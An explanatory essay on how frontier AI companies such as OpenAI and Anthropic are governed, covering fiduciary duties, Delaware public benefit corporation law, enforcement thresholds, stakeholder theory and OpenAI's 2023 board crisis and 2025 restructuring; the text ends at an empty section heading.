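# Corporate Governance of AI Companies: Stakeholder Influence and the Limits of Voluntary Commitments

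## How companies are governed and who counts as a stakeholder

Corporate governance is the set of rules and practices that determine who runs a company, who can remove them, and whose interests they must serve. Most of the rules are much older than AI. They matter at companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because these companies' decisions affect many people besides their owners. A new model from OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, affects teachers, office workers and people who have never used a chatbot, hardly any of whom have a vote at the company.

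All of these people are stakeholders, meaning anyone whose interests a company's decisions affect, including shareholders, employees, users, suppliers, local communities and the wider public. Companies, governments and campaigners have developed many ways to involve stakeholders in company decisions, from legal duties and trusts to public consultations and written promises. It is hard to judge how much power each of these gives stakeholders without knowing who holds power in an ordinary company.

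### Boards, managers and shareholders

In a US corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, usually at a yearly meeting. The board hires the chief executive, can fire them, and approves the biggest decisions, such as mergers. Managers make nearly all the other decisions, including most decisions about AI, such as what to train, how long to test it, and when to release it. Apart from electing directors, shareholders vote on only a few matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter (the company's founding document). They can also put proposals to a vote, but the results usually aren't binding.

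Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it serves. Care means informing themselves and thinking before they decide, and loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. Even when a decision turns out to be a mistake, American courts usually won't second-guess it if the directors acted in good faith, were reasonably well informed, and had no personal stake in it. A board that holds back a profitable product on safety grounds, and explains that a disaster would ruin the company, is therefore unlikely to lose in court.

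That freedom shrinks when someone offers to buy the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. In Gadinis's view, even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, rejecting his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

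Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an explanation of its own governance, that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Companies also often pay directors in shares. Lawyers disagree about whether directors may put customers or the public ahead of stockholders. Anthropic sets that debate aside because, it argues, every important means of holding directors accountable pushes them toward stockholders' financial interests anyway.

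Shareholders formally have power over the board, and the board has power over managers, but managers also influence the board. Directors meet only a few times a year and learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they supervise. Employees and investors can also force a board to reverse a decision it has the legal authority to make. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the firing were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Carter, 2026) lists boards' weak control over managers among the critical failures of present arrangements, along with the leverage of those who supply the enormous capital and the lack of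 any way to enforce safety commitments.

Owning shares doesn't guarantee a say either. Under dual-class stock, some shares carry more votes than others, usually so that founders stay in control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic warned buyers of its public shares that they generally could not change the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

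Control at the leading AI companies takes several forms. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our structure* and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, five months after SpaceX's, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

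| Company (December 2026) | Legal form | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints and can replace the directors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, publicly traded | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of directors; the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
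| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a conventional publicly traded corporation | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes |
| Meta | Conventional publicly traded corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| Microsoft | Conventional publicly traded corporation | No single shareholder; each share carries one vote |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | Conventional publicly traded corporation | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes |

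The size of a shareholder's stake is a poor guide to its control over a company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received roughly 27% of the company and the Foundation 26%, yet the Foundation appoints the whole board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could keep this power even after selling its entire stake, because the power comes with a separate special share.

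### Shareholder primacy

Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should run a company in the interests of its shareholders. Its most famous defence is the economist Milton Friedman's *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), written for the New York Times Magazine. The essay starts from the fact that an executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. People tend to remember only the headline, which said that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Elrick and Thies note that this exact wording appears just once in Friedman's writings. The full sentence adds the condition "so long as it stays within the rules of the game", by which Friedman meant open competition without deception or fraud.

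Friedman's argument is about legitimacy. When an executive cuts pollution further than the law requires and further than is good for the business, shareholders pay through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Any of them could have spent their own money on cleaner air. The executive has in effect taxed them and decided how to spend the proceeds. Taxing and spending are jobs for a government, and citizens have constrained them with elections, legislatures and courts because these powers are dangerous. The executive answers to none of those institutions. If business leaders are going to act as civil servants, Friedman concluded, a political process should select them. He also had a practical concern: knowing how to run a company doesn't make anyone an expert on inflation or poverty.

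This argument is better than its reputation suggests, and it counts against hoping that unelected AI executives will act as guardians of humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that Silicon Valley has echo chambers where people really think their work is for the good of humanity, and that someone inside one might not ask the right questions about what "public benefit" means.

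Friedman's reasoning allows for companies with goals besides profit, though his admirers sometimes overlook this. When owners set up a hospital or a school to provide a service, its managers owe them that service. By the same logic, if a company tells investors before they buy in that it will trade some profit for a public purpose, they have little ground for complaint when it does.

Friedman's argument is weakest where the rules of the game don't exist yet, because it treats profit-seeking as harmless only inside good rules. He anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, and replied that people who say this have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. That is a fair reply where voters have considered a question and said no, but it is much weaker where legislatures haven't reached the question, and weaker still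 where nobody can undo the harm later.

### Stakeholder theory

The usual opponent in this debate is R. Edward Freeman, a philosopher by training who wrote the 1984 book *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*. The book grew out of a course for AT&T managers that he and a colleague, James Emshoff, developed in 1977 and 1978. They defined a stakeholder as "any group or individual that can affect or is affected by" a corporation's goals, and they advised managers to have an explicit strategy for dealing with each such group.

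*The Stakeholder Approach Revisited* (Freeman, 2004) lays out the reasoning of the book it revisits. Whatever a company stands for, its actions affect other people and theirs affect it. Managers therefore have to understand how those people behave and what they value, and they will do better over time if they also know what the company stands for. They should apply that understanding at every level of the business, from overall strategy to day-to-day bargaining, and balance the various interests over time. Many readers took this as a call for corporate charity or an attack on shareholders. Freeman rejects both readings, arguing that shareholders are stakeholders too, that everyone's interests have to move in roughly the same direction in the long run, and that every way of running a firm must eventually produce a profit.

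This view is strongest where people without votes can still leave or retaliate. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated under pressure from employees and investors who had no formal vote on the matter. A manager who watches only the people with formal power will miss this kind of influence.

Friedman and Freeman disagree less than textbooks suggest. Friedman accepted that a large employer might spend money on its town to attract better workers, and objected mainly to calling this social responsibility. The difficult case for both is a decision that benefits shareholders and harms people who can do nothing about it. Friedman relies on the law to protect those people. Freeman's definition of stakeholders includes them, but his original reason for paying attention to a group was that it could affect the firm, or could reciprocate if the firm affected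 it. In 2004, he called his own chapters on reorganising business functions around stakeholders misguided. His theory gives managers a list of people to consider, but does not give those people a vote.

### Externalities and long time horizons

An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction between two parties imposes on a third party who never agreed to it. Factory smoke is the standard example of a cost, and a common example of a benefit is what people gain from the education of others. Suppose that a new model earns its maker $100 million and forces schools to spend $300 million on rewriting exams. Leaving aside what users gain, society as a whole is $200 million worse off, but the company's accounts show only the $100 million it earned.

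Anthropic bases the case for its own structure on this idea. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it, and so cannot charge it for harm or pay it for benefits. The larger these externalities are, the worse ordinary corporate governance serves the public, and Anthropic thinks AI's may be larger than any before. The harms could include national security risks, large-scale economic disruption and even threats to humanity, and the benefits could include enormous gains in health and safety. Anthropic adds that laws and social norms have not yet caught up, which is the gap in Friedman's argument. OpenAI likewise says that, unlike a conventional corporation, it must consider "the broader interests of all stakeholders".

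The problem is worse when the harm is far in the future. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year will value a $1 billion loss fifty years from now at about $21 million today, even if the company itself would bear it. Shareholders also can't lose more than they paid for their shares. They would lose their whole stake in a disaster that cost the world ten times the company's value, and no more than that in one that cost a thousand times its value.

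There is some reason to discount what the companies say about this, since it flatters them. Anthropic also writes that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in day-to-day decisions, because safety research depends on frontier models, which require revenue to build. That may well be true, but it is also a convenient belief for a company competing with other AI developers. Kreps expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", for instance when rivals offer models with fewer guardrails.

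### Who is affected, and who can take part

Stakeholders in an AI company differ greatly in how well they can protect their own interests. Employees know what happens inside the company and can quit. Business customers can switch to a competitor. Large suppliers also have leverage. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes, but Anthropic calls such holders "strategic business partners" and would presumably listen to their concerns. People who live near a data centre, writers whose books were used as training data, and workers whose jobs a model changes have far less bargaining power. Many of them live in countries where the company has no office.

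Some stakeholders can't take part at all. Young children are in this position, and people not yet born are even more completely excluded. Future people can't cancel a subscription, answer a survey or bring a lawsuit. They fit Freeman's definition because today's decisions may affect them enormously, though they can never affect the company in return. Somebody alive now has to act for them, perhaps a trustee, a regulator or a director with a written duty to the long term. Future people can't correct that representative or vote them out, so the representative is ultimately accountable to people alive today.

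### Four degrees of influence

Companies often say that they "engage" stakeholders or seek their "input", but these words can describe very different amounts of power. Stakeholders may be informed, be consulted, hold a decision right, or have enforcement power.

Suppose a company plans to release a model in September that writes homework in a pupil's style so well that teachers can't spot it. A national association of schools wants the company to wait until January to give teachers time to redesign coursework.

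If the association is only informed, it learns what the model can do and when it will arrive. With two months' notice, schools can move assessments into the classroom, but without notice they can only complain. Securities law requires companies to disclose some information, and Gadinis expects much more of this disclosure from Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly. By contrast, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making when it filed confidential paperwork for a share sale in June 2026. But these disclosures are written for investors and would give a head teacher little information about homework.

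Consultation means that the company asks for the schools' views but makes the decision itself. Suppose it lets teachers try the model for a month. They ask for the January release date and a log showing which passages the model wrote. The company builds the log but releases the model in September. The log is a real gain for the teachers, but they got it because the company chose to build it. The company also chose which teachers to ask, what to ask them, and whether to publish their answers.

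A decision right is a formal power to make, block or reverse a decision. For example, a company's charter could let a panel of school representatives delay any product for minors by up to 120 days, so a September launch would depend on the panel. How much influence a decision right gives depends on its terms. A seat on a board of seven is also a decision right, but its holder can lose every vote six to one. The power to choose directors is indirect, since the people who choose them must still wait to see what the directors do. Some people other than shareholders already have decision rights. At Germany's largest companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers.

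If the company goes ahead anyway, the result depends on who can enforce the delay. Suppose it releases the model in September and argues that the panel has no authority because the product is for general use, not for minors. If the panel's power rests only on the charter, shareholders may be able to sue, but the schools ordinarily cannot. If the company signed a contract with the association, the association can sue. If a statute requires the delay, a regulator or an attorney general can act, but the schools depend on a busy official deciding to take up the case.

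Stakeholders can have a right to enforce a commitment without a right to take part in decisions, or the reverse. Schools with no say over a model's release date might still be able to enforce a contract that protects pupils' data. A panel that can veto the release but can't go to court has to rely on the company's good faith. The speed of enforcement also matters. If a judge rules for the schools in February, they may get damages, but their pupils will have had the model since September.

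## The legal duties of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. A PBC is in most respects an ordinary company. Shareholders elect the board unless the charter gives that power to someone else, and directors owe the usual fiduciary duties. A few pages of the Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*, set out the differences, which are smaller than the name suggests.

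### What directors must do

Under section 362, the company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The statute defines this broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders' own. The effect may be artistic, medical, scientific or literary, among other kinds. A broad purpose can evidently count as specific, since Ortutay describes Anthropic's stated purpose as the long-term benefit of humanity through the responsible development of advanced AI.

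Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. It doesn't rank or weight the three. In the earlier example, a company plans to release a homework-writing model in September while schools ask it to wait until January. The release would materially affect teachers and pupils, so the board would break the rule if it never considered them. But it would almost certainly comply if it read a memo on their concerns, discussed it and released the model in September anyway.

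The September release would comply because the test for directors' decisions is so lenient. Directors satisfy their duties if they informed themselves, had no personal stake, and made a decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The release therefore passes even if ninety-nine sensible people out of a hundred would have waited until January and only one would have gone ahead. Courts are about as lenient with ordinary business decisions, so the public benefit form mainly widens the range of reasons that directors may act on.

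Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director with $50 million in company stock can vote to release a lucrative model and still count as disinterested, unless the same holding would create a conflict at an ordinary company. Directors also face little risk of paying damages themselves. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse them from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, failing to balance the three interests counts as neither unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

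At least once every two years, the company must also send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts about the company's performance against those standards, and an overall assessment. Because the board both chooses the standards and assesses the company's performance, an AI company could measure its benefit to humanity by the number of hospitals using its models and leave out the jobs its customers cut. Delaware law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outside body certify its performance, though a charter may require either.

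### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own a minimum stake, individually or together, on the day they sue. If the company isn't listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% of its outstanding shares. If it is listed, the minimum is 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. The two figures are equal for a company worth $100 million, so the minimum is $2 million for any larger listed company.

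The table applies this rule to four cases. Anthropic (2026) announced the $965 billion valuation when it raised money in May. The listed value comes from AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, values the Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company.

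| Company | Total value | Value of 2% | Holding needed to sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, unlisted (May 2026) | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, listed (November 2026) | About $1.5 trillion | About $30 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, unlisted (after its October 2025 reorganisation) | About $500 billion | About $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| A small listed PBC | $60 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

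While Anthropic was private, only its very largest shareholders, or a coalition of them, could have brought a case. Its listing cut the threshold by a factor of nearly ten thousand, to $2 million in shares. At the offering price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed, that is about 24,100 shares. A hundred people with $20,000 each in shares could meet the threshold by pooling their holdings. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so holders of Anthropic's public shares can qualify even though they generally can't change the outcome of a shareholder vote.

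Shareholders need about 24,100 shares to sue Anthropic's board for neglecting humanity's interests, which is still a higher bar than at a traditional corporation. Delaware sets no minimum holding for shareholders who sue on behalf of a traditional corporation, according to a note in H2O, a collection of free law casebooks, so one share can be enough to accuse its board of disloyalty.

Members of the public can't bring such a case unless they buy stock. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct, so these people have no duty to enforce. A practical argument for this rule is that if Anthropic's directors owed a legal duty to everyone their decisions affected, they could face billions of potential plaintiffs with opposite demands. A patient might sue to speed up the release of a medical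 model while a hospital clerk sued to delay it.

The PBC provisions leave enforcement to shareholders and give no role to a regulator or an attorney general. Shareholders have little reason to sue to protect the public benefit, since doing so often means asking the company to earn less. They can also sue for the opposite reason, because directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. A fund that thought Anthropic was spending too much on safety, for example, could sue over that. As of early 2026, there was no reported case of a shareholder winning a suit to protect a PBC's public benefit.

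If the schools in the homework example bought $2 million of shares in a listed PBC, they would then have to convince a judge that no sensible person could have approved a September release. Outsiders can still sue a PBC under other laws, such as copyright law, as they can any company.

### The sale of Twitter

Even if the duties are hard to enforce, the form may still help directors who want to put the public first. The law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they distrusted him. "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid," Gadinis told Ortutay. Directors of a PBC could weigh the harm to users and public debate against the extra money for shareholders, and might turn Musk down.

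Other legal scholars think Twitter's directors already had this freedom. In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) argue that Delaware's duty to get shareholders the highest price, known as the Revlon duty after a 1986 case, begins only when a board has decided to sell. Before that, the board could have kept its "poison pill", a defence that lets a board block an unwanted buyer, and justified it by arguing that the price was too low or that Musk threatened the company's culture. It could also have refused to sign unless Musk accepted better terms for employees.

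According to a reply on JD Supra, a website for legal writing, the outcome should surprise nobody because Delaware law lets directors of an ordinary company consider stakeholders only within limits.

These positions differ less than they seem to. A conventional board has broad discretion to refuse a high offer if it can argue that the company will be worth more to shareholders in the long run. The directors in Gadinis's example can't honestly argue that, because they think the price is excellent but the buyer is bad for the public. PBC status matters in that case because it makes harm to the public a legitimate reason to refuse in its own right.

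Twitter's directors did far less for stakeholders than the law allowed when they sold the company to Elon Musk. Musk paid $54.20 a share, 38% more than the price before news of the deal. The four top executives gained about $215 million, the outside directors about $93 million, and the other shareholders about $10.3 billion. Yet Bebchuk and colleagues found that the board obtained no limits on layoffs, no extra severance pay and no commitment to Twitter's stated values. It apparently didn't seek an informal promise either. The agreement also barred Twitter from promising employees more severance before the sale closed.

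A week after closing, Musk fired about half of the 7,500 employees. Paying each of the roughly 3,700 people fired $50,000 would have cost $185 million, or 1.8% of the other shareholders' gain. That seems unlikely to have stopped the deal, since holders of 98.6% of the shares approved it. A PBC with the same directors, on the same pay, could have signed the same agreement.

### What directors do with more discretion

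Constituency statutes offer broader evidence than Twitter alone of what directors do when the law lets them look after stakeholders. More than thirty US states have passed such statutes, many during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. These laws allow directors considering a sale to weigh its effects on employees, suppliers, customers and others as well as shareholders. Supporters hoped boards would use this freedom to protect people from the consequences of takeovers.

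Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, checked whether boards did so. They collected all the deals they could identify from 2000 to 2019 in which a private equity firm bought a public company under such a law for at least $50 million, a total of 110 deals in 17 states. Private equity firms buy companies to raise their financial returns, often by cutting costs, so a board that cared about stakeholders had good reason to ask for protections. For each deal, the researchers read the merger agreement and the documents sent to shareholders, looking for any term that limited what the buyer could do to stakeholders after the sale.

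The boards knew how to bargain. The median negotiation lasted almost six months, and in 78% of deals the board got the buyer to improve its terms. Shareholders received an average of 30% more than the earlier share price. Each company's executives together made an average of about $61 million on their shares and $24 million in other payments.

Stakeholders got very little:

- **Jobs:** 97% of the deals put no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire people.
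- **Pay:** 68% promised to maintain the pay or benefits of employees whom the buyer kept, typically for a year.
- **Customers, suppliers and creditors:** One deal protected customers, by committing the buyer to the company's existing privacy policy. None protected suppliers or creditors.
- **Communities and the environment:** 8% included a pledge to keep the headquarters where it was, and 4% a pledge to continue local investment or philanthropy. None protected the environment.

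In 94% of the deals, the agreement expressly denied employees and other outsiders the right to enforce even the promises meant to benefit them.

Bebchuk and colleagues then tested some more charitable explanations. One was that directors feared a court would impose Delaware's duty to get the highest price. But 58 of the deals took place in states whose courts had expressly rejected that duty, and 95% of those also left the buyer free to fire anyone. Another was that directors thought shareholders would vote down a deal that shared the gains. In 30 deals, the premium was above 25% and more than 70% of the outstanding shares supported the deal, so there was plenty of room to give something up. Only two of those deals contained any protection for stakeholders, and in one of them it was a promise to keep 25 particular employees.

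The remaining factor is the incentives of directors and executives, who own shares and whose pay and future careers depend partly on pleasing shareholders. When they sell the company, they gain nothing from protecting its workers and may lose money if the buyer pays less in return. Bebchuk and Tallarita had already made a general case against stakeholder governance on these grounds in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argue that it is worse than useless, because it frees executives from shareholders' oversight and encourages the public to rely on companies' goodwill when it should be pressing for legislation.

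The study has limits as evidence about AI companies. It covers only completed sales, so it leaves out any board that refused to sell for its employees' sake. Many directors are also about to leave when a company is sold. They might treat stakeholders better in a company they expect to keep running, if only because they would still need those people.

Defenders of the PBC form can also reply that it goes further than a constituency statute. Under Pennsylvania's law, for instance, directors "may" consider stakeholders' interests, while under Delaware's, directors of a PBC "shall" balance them. This difference matters little as long as hardly anyone can enforce the Delaware duty and nearly any decision satisfies it.

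A better defence is that the form was never meant to be enough on its own. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* says that it "confers discretion without directing its exercise". Bebchuk and colleagues studied shareholder-elected directors with conventional incentives. Directors chosen by people with no financial stake may use the same discretion differently, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have added such arrangements. On this view, PBC status protects a board that already wants to act for the public, but something else has to produce that board.

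Tallarita, who co-wrote the study, doubted in 2024 that insulating a board from investors would be enough, because someone would still have to make sure the board stuck to its mission. No contract can specify in advance whom to hire as chief executive, when to fire them, or how to trade revenue against safety in a particular case. He thinks AI companies should give outsiders both the legal power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it. Delaware's PBC law does nearly the opposite by leaving enforcement to shareholders.

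### Joining and leaving

Few listed companies have tried the form. Ortutay names the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. They show that a PBC can survive on the stock market, even though shareholders generally dislike a structure that gives the board more power at their expense. But they are weak evidence of how a PBC will behave when a very profitable product might also be very dangerous, because such businesses rarely face that situation.

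Veeva went public as a conventional company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. A company converts by amending its charter, which requires a shareholder vote. As late as 2017, Delaware's PBC law also provided for special votes and appraisal rights, which let dissenting shareholders demand a court-determined price for their shares. Delaware has since removed those provisions, making it easier for companies both to become PBCs and to stop being PBCs. Unless the charter requires more, the board and an ordinary majority of the shareholder vote can turn a PBC back into a conventional company.

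Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up a similar status after about a year. It had registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. On paper, Nevada's reporting rules were tougher than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report.

xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on reporting by CNBC. It did not announce the change publicly and had never published an impact report. At the time, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission for profit. As late as May 2025, his lawyer described xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI.

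## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

Directors of a public benefit corporation are free to put the public first, but someone has to choose directors who want to. At OpenAI, they are chosen by a nonprofit that has had authority over the business in one form or another since 2015. In that time, the nonprofit's board has fired the chief executive and had to reinstate him, and management has tried to end the nonprofit's control.

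### A charity that needed capital

OpenAI began as a tax-exempt Delaware nonprofit funded by donations. Its certificate of incorporation committed it to funding AI research and technology that "will benefit the public". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains that usually only fellow directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Delaware law does not give donors that right.

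Donations didn't cover OpenAI's computing costs. In 2019 it set up for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit, moved its employees into one of them with equity as part of their pay, and sold stakes to investors. The nonprofit's board still oversaw the whole enterprise. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to a hundred times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation".

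The cap was very loose. Microsoft invested about $13 billion, so a hundredfold cap would have let it collect $1.3 trillion before the nonprofit received any of the excess. The cap would matter only in an extreme future in which one company's AI does much of the world's paid work. Otherwise, investors and employees could still hope for the returns of a very successful startup.

### Five days in November 2023

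In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without consulting Microsoft or anyone else.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. On Sunday he went to the office to negotiate, but the talks stalled over who would sit on the board afterwards. The directors then hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to run the company. Late that night, Microsoft's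 chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

The employees' letter came out on Monday. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days before. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, but Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost theirs. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman.

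Legally, the directors could have refused. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had a vote, and neither could sue to enforce the charity's purposes. But if the board had held out, it might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing. Altman had once told an interviewer that its work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

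Threats to resign are often weak, because employees who quit lose their wages and can't be sure that their colleagues will follow. Microsoft's offer solved both problems by letting OpenAI's employees leave together, keep working with Altman, and go on being paid. Staying had also become risky. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year. After the firing, outside investors began backing away from such purchases and considered marking their OpenAI shares down to zero.

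Microsoft also had good reason to prefer Altman's return to a mass hiring of OpenAI's staff, because its share price had fallen when the news broke and its own products relied on OpenAI's models.

Nobody amended a charter that week. On Wednesday, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the same powers it had used on Friday, but most of the members who had used them were gone. The board had full decision rights, but those rights were useless against people who could leave and take the company's value with them.

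### The superstakeholder argument

The Harvard Law Review chapter uses this episode to argue that AI companies have been guarding against the wrong people. It starts from amoral drift, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time.

In Hart and Zingales's account, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company, planning to make it more profitable by making it "dirty". Each shareholder might prefer it clean, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome or feel responsible for it, so they all sell. Directors who expect such a bid make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs. The natural remedy is to take power away from shareholders, and Hart and Zingales suggest a few ways to do it, including a board like a charitable foundation's.

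OpenAI had such a board but drifted anyway. The chapter attributes this to OpenAI paying for scarce talent and computing with shares in its future profits, because startups have little else to offer. Employees on a plain salary generally want a stable employer, but those whose shares might be worth millions have more reason to want fast growth and to tolerate risk, as venture capitalists do. The chapter calls people and firms paid this way "superstakeholders". They want profit as shareholders do, but unlike ordinary shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving.

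The argument fits the events well, but there is little evidence for its account of people's motives, and the chapter concedes that it "can only speculate". Employees might have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board had barely explained itself. Stokel-Walker also reports that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. If so, the employees weren't clearly choosing profit over caution. An employee revolt against the delay of a particular model would be a better test of the argument.

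The conclusion holds whenever people the company can't replace want something different from what the board wants, even if they aren't motivated by greed. The public has particular reason to worry because the groups with the most power to affect an AI company may also have the largest financial stake in its growth.

The chapter considers two remedies. A company could grant employees more shares after, say, three years if it had met its safety goals, and fewer if it had not. But someone has to measure safety, and three years is too short to reveal dangers that may take decades to appear. A company could also sell bonds that it doesn't have to repay as long as it keeps to its mission, and use the money to pay people in cash. Few investors want to buy such bonds. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

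### How the first restructuring plan failed

In 2024 OpenAI decided that its cap on profits was still holding back investment. It proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit a "significant" stake. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the company and mainly given away money.

This time the objectors included an official with legal power, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Only voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect her. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises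 charitable assets there. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

Civil society groups had been pressing both officials to act. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped organise, asked them to block the plan. EyesOnOpenAI, which Bracy describes as a coalition of more than fifty nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, campaigned in California. It is hard to say how much these groups changed the outcome. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta dates his investigation back about a year and a half, to the spring of 2024, so it was probably under way before either campaign began. The coalitions had no right to decide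 the matter, but they supplied legal arguments and publicity to the officials who did, and the result moved a long way towards what the coalitions wanted.

| | Structure from 2019 | First plan (2024) | Settlement (October 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Its board oversees everything | None | It appoints and can remove every director |
| Investors' profits | Capped at up to 100 times their investment | No cap | No cap |
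| Nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the cap | A "significant" stake | 26% |
| Safety decisions | The nonprofit's board | Directors balance safety against profit | Directors consider only the mission; a nonprofit committee can halt releases |

The coalitions failed to save the profit cap. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received little if OpenAI were moderately successful and nearly everything if it were extremely successful. It now gets about a quarter of the value in either case. This is much better for a charity that wants to start spending soon, but much worse if OpenAI ends up with a large share of the world economy, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

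### What the settlement gives the Foundation

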